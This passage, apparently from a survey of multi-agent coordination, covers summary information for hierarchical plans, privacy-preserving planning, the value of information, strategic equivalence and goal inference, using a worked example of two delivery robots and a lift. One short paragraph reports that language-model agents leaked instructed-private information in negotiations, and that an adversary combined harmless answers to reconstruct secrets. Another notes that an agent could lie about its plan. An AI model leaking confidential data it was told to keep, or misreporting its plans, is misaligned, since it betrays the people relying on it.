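Experiments by Clement and colleagues show smaller but still useful gains. In one set, vehicles had to collect evacuees along single-lane roads without colliding. Methods that used summaries to choose among *or* options typically examined between a tenth and a hundredth as many search states as conventional ones. The best of them found the optimal plan within 3,500 states for 13 of 24 problems, only one more than the best conventional method. The worst conventional method found it for three. Clement and colleagues counted states because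 running times depend on how well each program is written, but the count leaves out any extra time spent processing summaries in each state.

A second set of problems, with teams of Mars rovers, shows when summaries are wasted effort. When the rovers competed only for a radio channel, the planner found solutions almost immediately, because all of a rover's uses of the channel merged into one entry in its summary. When they competed only for paths, few uses merged, because a rover seldom used the same path twice. Summaries still helped in most of these problems, but in many others they slowed the planner down, because it had to work through the abstract levels and then plan at the most detailed level anyway.

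Agents also need time to send the summaries. Clement and colleagues consider a hypothetical case with three agents, ten levels, three substeps per step and a solution at level five. Requesting one summary at a time takes 363 messages and about 1.1 megabytes, while sending everything at once takes three messages and 246 megabytes. With a delay of one second per message and a bandwidth of 100 kilobytes a second, their formula gives about six minutes for requesting summaries one at a time, 41 minutes for sending everything and 40 seconds for sending two levels at a time. Agents also reveal less than half of one per cent of the data when they send one summary at a time, and a little over one per cent when they send two levels at a time, which matters if they belong to rival firms. In the small factory example, however, so little information merged in the summaries that sending everything at once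 was usually quickest.

An agent with several goals can face the same problem as a group, because one of its plans may undo what another needs. Clement and colleagues note that Thangarajah, Padgham and Winikoff used summary information in 2003 to reschedule activities during execution. The early methods could not handle variables, so they needed separate conditions for "take load 1 to floor 3" and "take load 2 to floor 3". De Silva, Sardina and Padgham (2017), in *Addendum to: Summary Information for Reasoning About Hierarchical Plans*, derive summaries for plans with variables, such as "take load X to floor Y", which they consider essential for realistic agent programs. Their version covers plans that run one after another, so it leaves out the overlaps that make the factory difficult.

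### Finding steps that one agent can drop

Cox and Durfee use the same summaries that Clement uses to detect harm, but they look for steps that one agent can leave to another. They compare *postconditions*, the conditions that hold after a step is finished. Step q can replace step p if every *must* postcondition of p is also a *must* postcondition of q. In the household example, the kitchen cleaner's plan to clean the floor will leave the chairs moved, the dustpan full and the floor clean. If the floor cleaner sweeps, that will do all three, so the kitchen cleaner can drop its own step.

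The program that runs the test starts with each agent's whole job and expands the steps from the top. At first, the floor cleaner's step is "clean the kitchen floor", which it can do by sweeping or vacuuming, so a full dustpan is only a *may* and the step fails the test. One level down, sweeping has the full dustpan as a *must* and passes. The program then removes the kitchen cleaner's floor step and commits the floor cleaner to sweeping.

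The program also has to correct the order of events. The kitchen cleaner was going to mop after its own sweeping, so the program makes it wait for the floor cleaner to finish instead. The program discards any merge that would leave the agents waiting for each other in a circle. To save time, it doesn't expand a step whose effects don't overlap with anything in the other agent's current plan, since the substeps won't overlap either.

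A weakness of the test is that it compares all the effects of a step, without distinguishing those an agent wants from side effects. Vacuuming would leave the floor just as clean as sweeping, but it would not fill the dustpan. The program would therefore keep the kitchen cleaner's redundant sweeping, even though presumably nobody wants a full dustpan.

Comparing abstract steps can reveal overlaps that are invisible at the level of primitive actions. Suppose each agent cleans the room in two steps, but they divide the work differently:

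| | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen cleaner | Chairs moved, dog moved | Floor clean, cupboards shut |
| Floor cleaner | Chairs moved, cupboards shut | Floor clean, dog moved |

Neither agent has a primitive step that achieves every effect of one of the other's steps, so a program that compared individual primitive steps would find nothing to merge. But both agents' complete jobs have the same four effects, so either agent can do the whole job for both. A program could find this merge by trying groups of primitive steps, but the number of possible groups doubles with each extra step. The hierarchy supplies one sensible grouping in advance, but the top-down search will miss the useful grouping if the hierarchy doesn't contain it.

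Cox and Durfee compared the top-down search with a search of primitive steps only. They used hierarchies of depth five with two substeps per step, and averaged 30 runs for each data point. As the number of possible merges rose, the time for the top-down search stayed roughly flat, while the time for the primitive search grew linearly. The top-down search took less time because one merge near the top replaces many at the bottom, each of which requires the program to repair the order of events and check it for cycles. The test covered at most ten possible merges, on regular hierarchies without conflicts, so it gives little evidence about large or irregular plans.

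The top-down search considers every combination of partly expanded plans, which Cox and Durfee say slows it significantly. This makes it more likely that the search will take more effort than the merges save. Their eventual aim was for agents to decide when merging is worth attempting, and at what level of detail, but the program they tested does not make this decision.

### Showing only the public part of a plan

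Agents can also save effort by exchanging only the conditions that matter to other agents. DSIPE, a distributed planning system that desJardins and Wolverton described in 1999, filters out conditions that are irrelevant to the other planners. Brafman and Domshlak's planning language MA-STRIPS (2008) gave such filtering a precise basis. *Best-First Width Search for Multi Agent Privacy-preserving Planning* (2019) explains that in their scheme, a fact is *private* to an agent if no other agent needs it or can change it. An action is private if all its preconditions and effects are private, and otherwise it is *public*.

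Private actions cannot directly affect other agents, so all interactions happen through public ones. Agents therefore need to know only one another's public actions, with any private conditions removed, to look for interactions. According to *Distributed Heuristic Forward Search for Multi-Agent Systems* (2013), an agent in a privacy-preserving planner reveals only this about itself. Blue would have to reveal that it can call the lift and ride it up or down, but not what it carries or how it gets to the lobby.

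Such a list would be a good way for Amber to discover that the two robots might interact. But it covers only what Blue can do, so Amber would have to wait for the finished plan to learn whether they will ride together today. In *Privacy Preserving Multi-Agent Planning with Provable Guarantees* (2018), a solution consists of all the agents' public actions in order, which would include Blue's ride.

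Removing private conditions can also hide links that other agents would find useful. *Partial Disclosure of Private Dependencies in Privacy Preserving Planning* (2021) gives an example in which rovers share sensors that they collect from base stations. Collecting a sensor and photographing a rock are both public actions, but a rover keeps private which sensors it is holding. Another rover can see both actions on the list, but not that the first makes the second possible. MA-STRIPS also limits how agents can share facts. As the survey *Cooperative Multi-Agent Planning* (2017) points out, a fact is known either to one agent or to all of them, so Blue could not share something with Amber and hide it from a third robot.

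The division into public and private does not keep everything private, either. While the agents search for a plan together, they send one another descriptions of possible states. They can encrypt the private facts, but *Novelty Messages Filtering for Multi Agent Privacy-preserving Planning* (2019) explains that other agents can still see that a private fact exists and when it changes. From this they can infer that the agent has private actions and what those actions do. For example, if an encrypted fact about Blue changed whenever Blue came back from the basement, Amber might guess that Blue unloads there.

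One remedy is for agents to send less. *Differentially Private Multi-Agent Planning for Logistic-like Problems* (2020) describes a planner called Secure-MAFS, in which an agent avoids sending two states that differ only in their private parts, since others could learn something by comparing them. It also measures leakage as the uncertainty others had before the messages minus the uncertainty they have afterwards. Before hearing from Blue, Amber assigns a probability of 0.4 to Up and 0.6 to Down, which is an uncertainty of 0.97 bits. A message that reveals the direction leaks all of it. Blue cannot keep the direction private and still let Amber find the synergy, because Amber needs to know the direction to catch the shared ride.

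Recent work on robot routes raises the same difficulty. *Privacy Preserving Multi Agent Path Finding* (2026) defines *k-privacy*, which requires that planning messages never narrow an agent's possible location at any moment to fewer than k places. Ordinary route planning is the case k = 1. If Blue could only be upstairs or in the basement at noon, a planner with k = 2 could not reveal to Amber which. The definition counts possible places regardless of how likely each one is, so the planner would still satisfy k = 2 if Amber were 99% sure that Blue was upstairs, as long as the basement remained possible.

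Agents built on language models leak private information in a less controlled way, because they negotiate in ordinary language and have no formal boundary between public and private facts. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) cites a study in which leakage in negotiations reached 56%, even though the agents were explicitly told not to disclose the information. It also cites work in which an adversary combined harmless answers from several agents to reconstruct facts none of them had stated.

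### Plans from agents with their own interests

Most of these methods were designed for agents that want to help one another. In GPGP, an agent deciding whether to break a commitment considers how much it is worth to the others. A self-interested agent would do this only if breaking the commitment would later harm its own interests.

Cox and Durfee's program looks for the merges that reduce the agents' total cost, which can leave one of them worse off. Suppose the floor cleaner can vacuum at a cost of 3 or sweep at a cost of 5, and the kitchen cleaner can sweep at a cost of 4. Without a merge, the floor cleaner vacuums and the kitchen cleaner sweeps, for a total of 7. If the floor cleaner sweeps for both, the total falls to 5, so the program recommends the merge. But the merge raises the floor cleaner's own cost by 2, so it will agree only if the kitchen cleaner pays it at least 2. The kitchen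 cleaner will pay at most 4, the cost it avoids by not sweeping. Cox and Durfee do not work out how to set such a payment.

Clement and colleagues' search can suit self-interested agents better. In the factory, it discards a solution only if another lets at least one manager finish earlier without making any finish later. The remaining solutions favour different managers, who can bargain over them, though the algorithm does not specify how.

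A harder problem is that every comparison relies on the plans the agents hand over. Decker and Lesser explicitly assume that agents do not lie on purpose and that agents believe what they are told. The algorithm derives the *must* and *may* conditions from the plans, so the conditions are no more reliable than the plans are. Blue gains whenever Amber waits, so it could hand over a plan to go up even when it is going down.

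## What an agent needs to know about the others

An agent can often find the interactions that matter to it while knowing much less than the other agent's full plan, as Amber could from Blue's destination alone. How much it needs to know depends on which interactions it is looking for.

### From presence to beliefs

The least an agent can know about another is that it exists. On its first day in the building, Amber might find the lift missing at odd times and assume it is faulty. Once Amber knows there is another robot, it can slow down at blind corners and start looking for the cause of the delays, even if the other robot doesn't know about Amber. Durfee (2001), in *Scaling Up Agent Coordination Strategies*, gives the example of a driver who does all the coordinating when passing a distracted driver.

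An agent must observe more to learn which resources the other agent uses, and so where the two might interact. Organisations often supply this knowledge by giving their members roles. Durfee points out that agents who know one another's roles know whom they need to talk to and about what.

To know whether to expect a shared ride or a long wait, Amber also has to predict what Blue will do. But predicting actions shows only how the agents' current plans will interact. Suppose Blue goes upstairs every afternoon to fetch a parcel, and Amber comes down empty at about the same time. Amber would learn from Blue's movements only to keep out of the way on the ramp. If Amber also knew that Blue wanted the parcel downstairs, it could see that it might bring the parcel down itself and save Blue the trip. Knowing what others want also shows which conflicts the agents can't resolve by changing their plans,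 as when two robots both want the last charge.

Another agent's beliefs matter when they are mistaken. If Blue wants to go up but believes the lift is broken, it will take the ramp. If Amber knew only Blue's goal, it would wait at the lift for Blue, who would not come. If Amber also knew Blue's belief, it could tell Blue that the lift works, and they could ride together. Blue may also have beliefs about Amber, including beliefs about what Amber believes, and this nesting can continue indefinitely. Vidal and Durfee (1995), in *Recursive Agent Modeling Using Limited Rationality*, therefore designed an algorithm that lets an agent pick out the nested models that matter to its choice and prune the rest.

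Each of these kinds of knowledge usually takes more evidence or computation to acquire than the one before, but an agent need not acquire them in order. For example, someone might tell Amber what Blue wants before Amber knows how Blue will try to get it.

### Goals or habits

An agent's *habits* are the regularities in what it has done, such as Blue going down on six days out of ten. Amber can record them by counting. The argument for modelling goals as well is that they are more stable than actions, predict behaviour in new situations, and reveal synergies that no one has acted on yet. Each of these three claims is open to an objection.

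During a single delivery, Blue may stop, reverse and go round a cleaning trolley, but its goal stays the same. From one delivery to the next, its goal changes. Durfee describes the ability to decide flexibly which goals to pursue as a characteristic of intelligent agents, and one that makes them harder to predict. At the lift, Blue's habits are steadier than its goals, because its destination changes with every errand while its habit of going down on six days in ten might last for months. Blue also has a more lasting goal, to complete its firm's deliveries, but Amber can't use that to work out which way Blue is going today. More general goals tend to last longer but are less useful for predicting what an agent will do.

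The second premise is stronger. If the ramp closes for the first time, Amber has no record of what Blue does when the ramp is closed. But if Amber knows that Blue wants to get upstairs, it can predict that Blue will take the lift. However, this prediction also depends on what Blue believes and how sensibly it chooses. If Blue hasn't heard about the closure, it will go to the ramp first. Even in a familiar situation, an agent's goal may not determine what it does. If two equally short corridors lead to the lift, Amber can't predict from Blue's goal which one it will take, though Blue's record may show that it takes the left one nine times in ten.

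A record of Blue's behaviour doesn't show unexploited synergies, because it contains only what Blue has done, and Blue has never handed its parcel to Amber. To think of that handover, Amber must know what Blue wants done and consider who else could do it. This search can be long because, as Durfee notes, n agents with b actions each have bⁿ combinations of actions between them, so ten robots with five actions each have nearly ten million. Without the payoffs, Amber still wouldn't know whether it would lose more by carrying the parcel than Blue loses by making the trip.

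So an agent has good reason to model goals when circumstances are new, or when it suspects there are gains nobody is taking. In a building with settled routines, knowing the others' habits will often be enough. An agent can also combine the two, as Amber does when it models Blue's goals and sets the odds at 0.4 and 0.6 from a record of how often Blue has each one.

### What a piece of information is worth

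The *value of information* is the expected payoff of deciding with a piece of information minus the expected payoff of deciding without it. Without knowing where Blue is going, Amber takes the ramp and gets 6. If it could learn Blue's destination for certain before choosing, it would do the following:

- if Blue is going up (probability 0.4), wait and get 10
- if Blue is going down (probability 0.6), take the ramp and get 6

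Amber's expected payoff would be 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.6, so the information is worth 7.6 − 6 = 1.6. If finding out would use time or battery worth more than 1.6 to Amber, it should take the ramp without asking. Blue also benefits when Amber knows, since Blue's expected payoff rises from 5.4 to 6.6.

The value of knowing which way Blue is going depends on p, the probability that Blue is going up. When p is below one half, Amber would otherwise take the ramp, so the information gains it 4 whenever Blue is going up, an average of 4p. When p is above one half, Amber would otherwise wait, so the information gains it 4 whenever Blue is going down, an average of 4(1 − p). The value peaks at 2 when p is one half. If Blue went up only one day in twenty, the value would be 0.2.

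A fact that would not change Amber's choice is worth nothing. This is true of Blue's cargo, and also of some facts that improve Amber's predictions. Suppose that Blue's errands are split equally between mornings and afternoons, and that it goes up on 45% of mornings and 35% of afternoons. Knowing the time of day gives Amber a better estimate, but both figures are below one half, so it takes the ramp either way and gains nothing. If the figures were 75% and 5%, Amber would wait in the mornings for an expected 8 and take the ramp in the afternoons for 6. Knowing the time of day would then be worth 1, because Amber would average 7 instead of the 6 it would get by always taking the ramp.

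These calculations assume that Blue does the same thing whether or not Amber is informed. When other agents react to what an agent knows, knowing more can leave it worse off. Suppose the two rival couriers meet at the narrow crossing, where the first across gets 4, the second gets 1 and each gets −10 in a collision. If they notice each other and toss a coin for who goes first, each gets 2.5 on average. But if one is plainly reading its delivery list and hasn't seen the other, the other will wait, and the distracted courier gets 4. Looking up would lower its average payoff by 1.5. Being distracted helps only if the other courier is paying attention.

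### Durfee's case for knowing less

Usually, though, the reason to do without information is the time and effort it takes. In the abstract of a talk on coordination, Durfee accepts that agents generally coordinate better when they are more aware of one another. But they have to acquire this awareness, keep it up to date and reason about it, which can make the whole group slower to respond. He concludes that cooperating agents can arguably gain from deliberately knowing less about each other and revealing less about themselves.

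His work indicates that agents can safely do without some knowledge of one another. A robot that interacts only with a few neighbours can ignore all the others, so adding more robots elsewhere doesn't make its problem harder. Agents also don't need the details of one another's plans when an abstract description is enough, which is the idea behind summary information. And they don't need to know who else wants a resource if an organisation has already allotted each of them what its role requires.

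The talk also describes *decoupling*, which lets agents plan without knowing one another's schedules. They agree on limits in advance, and each can then rearrange its own activities within them. Amber might have the lift for the first five minutes of every ten and Blue for the second five. Neither would need to know the other's errands, and they would never get in each other's way, but they would also never ride up together. Decoupling can therefore remove synergies as well as conflicts, so it suits cases where the agents had little to gain from meeting.

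Sleight and Durfee warn in *Effective Influence Abstractions for Organizational Design* that guidelines that are too abstract may not direct agents towards useful joint activity, or may leave them to solve complex coordination problems by themselves. For example, "Keep the lift free when others need it" is easy to remember but doesn't specify when Amber should wait.

A group can sometimes do better with less information, even when the information takes no effort to get. Imagine ten robots queuing for two lifts, with two at one and eight at the other. If all eight learn about the shorter queue and move at once, that queue grows to ten and the other lift stands idle. If only three learn of it and move, both queues become five. The problem would also be milder if the robots were slower to switch. Rustogi and Singh (1999), in *Be Patient and Tolerate Imprecision*, found that coordination depends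 largely on the agents' inertia and the precision that the task requires. Changes in these could alter or even reverse the effects of the agents' other attributes.

### Separating relevant from irrelevant information

Durfee's argument does not explain how an agent can tell what it doesn't need to know. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Who Needs to Know?*, give a precise answer based on *best responses*, the policies that give an agent its highest expected payoff against a particular policy of the others. They call two policies of another agent *strategically equivalent* if the agent has the same set of best responses to both. The agent doesn't need information that only distinguishes between equivalent policies, because that information cannot change what the agent should do.

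This relation sorts the other agent's possible policies into classes, and an agent that knows which class the other's policy belongs to knows enough to respond optimally. Lauffer and colleagues prove that no coarser division would suffice, because an agent that confused policies from different classes would no longer know its full set of best responses.

In one of their small examples, the first player chooses A or B and the second chooses C, D or E. Both get 1 if A meets C or E, or if B meets D, and both get 0 otherwise. The first player needs to know only whether D is more likely than C and E together, less likely, or equally likely, not how the second divides its choices between C and E. Amber's problem has the same form. If Blue chose its direction at random, Amber would need to know only whether the probability of Up was above, below or equal to one half.

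This test doesn't measure how much a relevant fact is worth, because it represents an agent's knowledge as the set of policies the other agent might be following, without probabilities. Blue's destination is therefore relevant even if Blue goes up only one day in a hundred, although learning it would then be worth only 0.04 to Amber. An agent could use the test to discard irrelevant facts, then use the value of information to decide which of the rest are worth finding out.

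### Working backwards with the Bellman backup

The classes are simple to find when each agent acts only once. The agent lists the other's possible actions, works out its own best responses to each, and groups the actions that have the same best responses. Over several steps, it would have to list the other's policies instead, and that list becomes too long. If every step leads to one of two states, a four-step policy has to cover 15 situations. With two actions available in each, the other agent has 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible policies.

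Lauffer and colleagues avoid this list by adapting the *Bellman backup*, a standard calculation that finds the value of a situation from the values of the situations that can follow it. Their algorithm starts at the last step and groups the other agent's actions into classes by the best responses to them and the resulting payoff. It then moves back one step and pairs each action the other agent could take there with each class of later behaviour. For each pair, it adds the immediate payoff to the value of what follows and finds the agent's best actions. Pairs with the same best actions and value go into one class. The algorithm repeats this until it reaches the first step.

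Two policies therefore belong together if they make the same actions best now, with the same value, and remain equivalent after each of those actions and any observation that might follow. The algorithm must track values because the agent can't compare its actions at one step without knowing what each will lead to at the next. In the example with two actions and two possible next states, if each next state has two classes, there are only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations to examine at each decision.

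### How much cooks need to know

Lauffer and colleagues tried the algorithm on Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and a common score. In one kitchen, the cooks have seven time steps to make a soup, and the onion must go into the pot exactly one step after the tomato. The partner's policies fall into two classes, depending on which cook takes the onion and which takes the tomato. When the pot blocks the cooks' view of each other, there are six classes, because each cook must also know whether the tomato will go in on step 4, 5 or 6.

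In a second kitchen, the partner's policies fall into two classes, depending on who first occupies the one useful central tile. In the third, Lauffer and colleagues were surprised to find that all of the partner's policies fall into a single class, even though the cooks have to move round a central island without colliding, choose between two pots and decide who fetches which vegetable. Neither cook needs to know anything about the other in advance, because each can watch what the other does and adapt.

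Lauffer and colleagues conclude that advance knowledge matters in Overcooked only when the agents must choose between incompatible joint plans at the same moment. Such moments are rare, which they think explains why programs trained without any human data can play the game fairly well with people. If so, an agent that can see the others and react in time needs a less detailed model of them than one that must commit early. Amber must commit early if the lift doors close before it can see which way Blue is going.

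For the second and third kitchens, the algorithm considered only policies in which each cook already responds well to the other, so a single class doesn't mean that a cook can do well with any partner. The tasks also lasted only 7 to 11 steps, and Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that larger problems will need approximations.

### What survives when payoffs differ

The cooks share one score, so each wants the other to do well. The definition of strategic equivalence doesn't require a shared score. It uses only the agent's own payoffs, so Amber's classes would be the same whether Blue were a teammate or a rival. Lauffer and colleagues state that their theory extends to agents with different payoffs, but their algorithms work only for shared ones.

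Deciding which policies to sort would be harder. A cook can work out from the shared score what a competent partner might do. Amber would need to know Blue's payoffs to do this, and in a real building it might not know them.

Self-interested agents may also need facts that the definition treats as irrelevant. When Blue is going down, Amber's best response is to take the ramp, however much Blue would gain if Amber held the door. If the robots cannot make deals, the size of that gain doesn't matter to Amber. But if they can pay each other, Amber needs to know whether Blue's gain is large enough to cover Amber's loss from holding the door. The definition can account for this if Amber's options include offering Blue a deal, because Amber's best response then depends on what Blue would accept. An agent that sorted Blue's policies without considering deals would discard the information it needed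 to find one.

### Modelling effects instead of agents

In *influence-based abstraction*, an agent models only how others affect the part of the environment that matters to it. To compute an exact best response, an agent would normally need a model of the whole environment and of everything the other agents have done and observed. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) calls such a model computationally intractable, even when the other agents' policies are fixed.

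The agent starts instead with a *local model*, which must contain all the variables that directly affect its observations and payoff. Amber's might include its own position, the floor the lift is on and whether the door is open, but not Blue's cargo or the corridors that Amber never uses. Some of what is left out can still affect the local variables. For example, Blue can call the lift away. The agent therefore adds the *influence* of everything outside the model, as probabilities for how it will change the local variables. For Amber, this might be the probability that the lift leaves in the next minute, given what Amber has seen the lift do so far. Amber then has an ordinary single-agent decision problem, in which Blue is represented only by its effect on the lift's movements.

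This simplification need not make the agent's policy any worse. *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction* (2020) explains that the best policy in the local model with the exact influence is also a best response in the full problem. It makes no difference to Amber whether Blue uses the lift twice an hour or two robots use it once each, as long as the lift's movements follow the same pattern.

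The guarantee holds only while the other agents' policies are fixed. If Blue starts calling the lift earlier because Amber has begun to wait for it, Amber has to work out the influence again. The abstraction also hides some synergies. Amber could learn from the lift's movements when to catch a ride up, but not that Blue has a parcel upstairs that Amber could bring down. Knowing the influence is enough to respond well to others' current behaviour, but an agent that hopes to change that behaviour will usually need to know their goals.

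### Merging models that lead to the same choice

An agent that models others' goals can still reduce the number of possibilities it considers. Two models of another agent are *behaviourally equivalent* if they predict the same behaviour, even if they include different goals or beliefs. For example, Blue might be on any one of ten equally likely errands, four upstairs, four on the ground floor and two in the basement. If Amber cares only about which floor Blue takes the lift to, it can merge the ten models into three, with summed probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

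Strategic equivalence lets Amber go further. If its best response to both the ground floor and the basement is the ramp, it can merge those two destinations and keep only Up at 0.4 and Down at 0.6. Models that predict the same behaviour always have the same best response, but the converse does not always hold. Lauffer and colleagues mention related 2007 work by Pynadath and Marsella on the minimal models of others' beliefs that an agent needs for its decisions.

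Merging models may be safe for one decision but not for the next. If Amber later needs to know when the lift will return, it can no longer treat the basement and the ground floor as interchangeable, because one trip takes longer. Amber may also want to learn from what Blue does next, but it cannot use a merged model to judge whether a four-minute absence is more likely to mean the basement. An agent can merge models permanently only if every prediction it will later need is the same under each of them.

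### Interactions that agents can afford to ignore

So far, the agent has left out only information that makes no difference to its best choice. It can often leave out much more if it accepts a slightly worse result. In *Challenges for Multi-Agent Coordination Theory Based on Empirical Observations*, Lesser and Corkill (2014) collected findings from several decades of work on cooperative systems and argued that agents usually depend on one another less than a list of their interactions would suggest.

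In one case, Xuan and colleagues first solved a two-agent problem as if both agents always knew each other's state, which would have required a message at every step. They found that many of these messages were unnecessary even for an optimal result. When each agent instead used the other's policy to guess its likely state, the agents could eliminate much more communication with only slightly worse results. Mostafa studied a class of problems in which the interactions seemed to call for communication, but had great difficulty finding an instance where the best strategy used any.

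Zhang and Lesser applied a similar idea to a network of learning agents. They looked for places where not knowing another agent's current state would do little harm, and used these to break one large coordination problem into many small ones. Lesser and Corkill infer that agents should attend to the interactions that could significantly affect the overall result, and should judge those interactions by the states the other agents are likely to be in.

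In an extended version of the paper, Lesser and Corkill also describe a "sweet spot" in which complex coordination is worthwhile, when workloads are intermediate or the agents' behaviour is predictable enough to plan around. Agents with very little work seldom interfere with one another, and coordination cannot help agents that have far too much. Simple strategies do well in both cases, and also when behaviour is too variable to predict.

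Lesser and Corkill say that these observations still lack a general theory, and they offer their explanations as hypotheses. Their main hypothesis is that most coordination mistakes do little harm or can be corrected later. This is less likely to hold for self-interested agents, since an agent that gains from another's mistake has no reason to help correct it. It is also untrue of the couriers at the crossing, who each lose 10 from a single mistake. Amber's loss from ignoring Blue's destination is not small either, at 1.6 of a possible 7.6, or about a fifth.

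## Inferring goals from behaviour

Amber would gain 1.6 on average from knowing which way Blue is going. It can get part of that gain without Blue's help, because a robot going up tends to move differently from one going down. *Goal inference* means working out an agent's goal from what it does. Many researchers call it goal recognition, or *plan recognition* if the observer also wants to know the agent's remaining steps.

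### Updating a belief about a goal

Before it sees anything, Amber gives Up a probability of 0.4. This is its *prior*. Bayes' rule turns a prior into a *posterior*, the probability of a goal after an observation O:

P(goal | O) = P(O | goal) × P(goal) / P(O)

P(O | goal) is the *likelihood*, the probability that an agent with that goal would do what Amber saw. P(O) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the goals, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to 1.

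Suppose robots queue on one side of the lift to go up and on the other to go down. Blue sometimes has to steer round people, so its first turn is only a rough guide. It turns towards the upward queue with probability 0.8 if it is going up and 0.2 if it is going down. When Amber sees this turn, it calculates:

- Up: 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32
- Down: 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12

The posterior probability of Up is 0.32 / 0.44, or 0.73. Waiting is now worth about 7.8 to Amber, so it should wait. If Blue turns the other way, the posterior for Up falls to 0.14 and waiting is worth 3.1, so Amber should take the ramp, which is worth 6.

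Blue turns towards the upward queue on 44% of days. Amber's average payoff is therefore 0.44 × 7.82 + 0.56 × 6 = 6.8, compared with 6 if it never looked. The clue adds 0.8, half of what certainty would add. On 12% of days Amber still waits for Blue when Blue is going down, and on 8% it misses a shared ride.

A second clue of the same strength would raise the posterior to 0.91, but only if it were independent of the first given Blue's destination. If Blue swerves round a trolley and holds the new heading for another second, Amber has seen the same clue twice. Amber may also misread the clue. As Albrecht and Stone point out, robots often can't observe one another's actions directly and have to infer them from changes in the environment. If Amber's camera got the direction of one turn in ten wrong, the clue's value would drop from 0.8 to 0.56.

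The rule is simple arithmetic, but finding the likelihoods is hard. Amber could estimate them from Blue's past trips if it found out afterwards where Blue had gone, but this would not work in new situations. Most methods of goal inference try to calculate the likelihoods instead.

### Plan libraries and planning in reverse

The older approach uses a *plan library*, a list of goals with known plans for reaching each. The observer looks for goals whose plans contain the actions it has seen. A library for Blue might list delivering upstairs (collect a parcel, go to the lift, ride up) and recharging (go to the lift, ride down, dock). If Blue collects a parcel, the observer can rule out recharging. But someone has to write the library, and Blue may take a route that nobody listed.

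Ramírez and Geffner's *Plan Recognition as Planning* (2009) replaced the library with a description of the available actions and their effects, from which a planning program can construct plans for any goal. A goal remains a possible explanation if at least one optimal plan for it contains the observed actions in the order they occurred. To test this, the program finds an optimal plan for the goal, then the best plan that includes the observed actions in that order. If the two plans are equally good, the program keeps the goal.

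In one example, an agent is rearranging six lettered blocks into a tower that spells "year", "yeast" or "tray". The observer sees three of its moves. Each word takes at least 14 moves to build, but only "tray" can be built in 14 moves that include those three, so the program identifies "tray" as the agent's goal.

The test assumes that the agent never wastes a move. An agent that makes one detour may fit none of the goals, and the program would then rule out all of them, including the right one. Ramírez and Geffner's *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010) removes this weakness by giving each goal a probability. For each goal, a planner finds the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions and the cost of the cheapest plan that doesn't. With Δ for the first cost minus the second, the likelihood is

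P(O | goal) = 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ))

The positive constant β sets how strongly the agent prefers lower-cost plans. If including the observed actions does not change the cost, Δ is 0 and the likelihood is one half. If the observed actions are a detour, Δ is positive and the likelihood falls towards 0. If avoiding them would have been a detour, Δ is negative and the likelihood rises towards 1.

Suppose Blue is in an open hall and can move one square at a time, up, left or right on Amber's map. Goal M is three squares straight up. Goals L and R are also three squares up, but one square to the left and one to the right. Blue's first move is up. This move lies on a shortest path to each goal, so the 2009 test would keep all three. But a robot going to L or R needs 4 moves whether it starts by moving up or sideways towards its goal, while a robot going to M needs 3 moves if it starts by moving up and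 5 if it starts sideways. With β = 1 and equal priors, the posteriors are 0.47 for M and 0.27 each for L and R, because a robot going to M is more likely to move up first.

Ramírez and Geffner show how the method works on an imperfect agent in a grid with six possible goals, where the agent wanders towards goal E without taking a shortest path. The observer rates goals A, B and C most likely for the first three steps, C and D after step 7, and E clearly most likely after step 11. The observer is wrong for more than half of the walk, so the right answer could come too late for an agent that has to act on it.

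They tested the method on six kinds of problem, with 15 problems for each amount of evidence. They chose a hidden goal and a plan for it, then gave the program between 10% and 100% of the plan's actions. In a problem with 20 possible words and half the actions visible, the true word was always among the top-ranked goals when an optimal planner calculated the costs, and on average only 2.2 words tied for first place. Each problem took the optimal planner about 24 minutes. A fast planner that stopped at the first plan it found took 53 seconds, but the true word was among the top-ranked goals only 54% of the time. In a delivery problem with ten goals, the fast planner took five seconds and did as well as the optimal one, which took nearly 14 minutes. The accuracy an observer loses by using a faster planner therefore depends heavily on the problem.

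In these tests, the observed actions came from a stored plan. No agent stood to gain or lose from the observer's conclusion, so the results apply to agents that ignore the observer.

The method can also mislead because it compares only the best plan of each kind and ignores how many equally good plans there are. If Blue can reach the lift by four equally short corridors and only one passes the storeroom, the chance of seeing Blue there should be about a quarter, but the formula gives one half.

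Later work mainly addresses how long the calculation takes. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) states that finding the goals with the smallest cost difference is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as the NP-complete problem of learning another agent's automaton. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning* (2019) calls the standard calculation unrealistic for an agent that must infer others' intentions quickly, and suggests computing the plan costs in advance. Amber could do this for the lift, since the building's layout rarely changes.

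### Inverse planning

Cognitive scientists came to a similar method by asking how people guess one another's goals. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, propose that people have a rough model of how an agent with a given goal would plan, and use it to infer goals from actions. The modelled agent usually picks the action with the lowest expected cost, choosing each action with a probability proportional to e^(−β × cost). If two routes differ in cost by 1, an agent with β = 1 takes the lower-cost route 73% of the time, and an agent with β = 3 takes it 95% of the time. These probabilities are the likelihoods in Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of each goal given the observed actions.

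Unlike Ramírez and Geffner's method, this method builds up the likelihood action by action and is meant to match human judgements. In the first experiment, 16 people watched short animations of an "alien", a moving dot, in a maze with three marked goals. Each animation stopped partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. The 99 clips varied in the path, the position of one goal, and whether the wall in the middle had a gap. In the second experiment, another 16 people saw longer stretches of the paths and rated what the alien had been aiming for at an earlier point.

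Baker and his colleagues compared the ratings with three inverse-planning models and with a simple rule that the goal is whichever one the latest move points to. The figures are correlations with people's average ratings.

| Model | Goal at this moment | Goal at an earlier moment |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Goal may change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Possible subgoal before the final goal | 0.93 | 0.58 |
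| Direction of the latest move | 0.96 | 0.91 |

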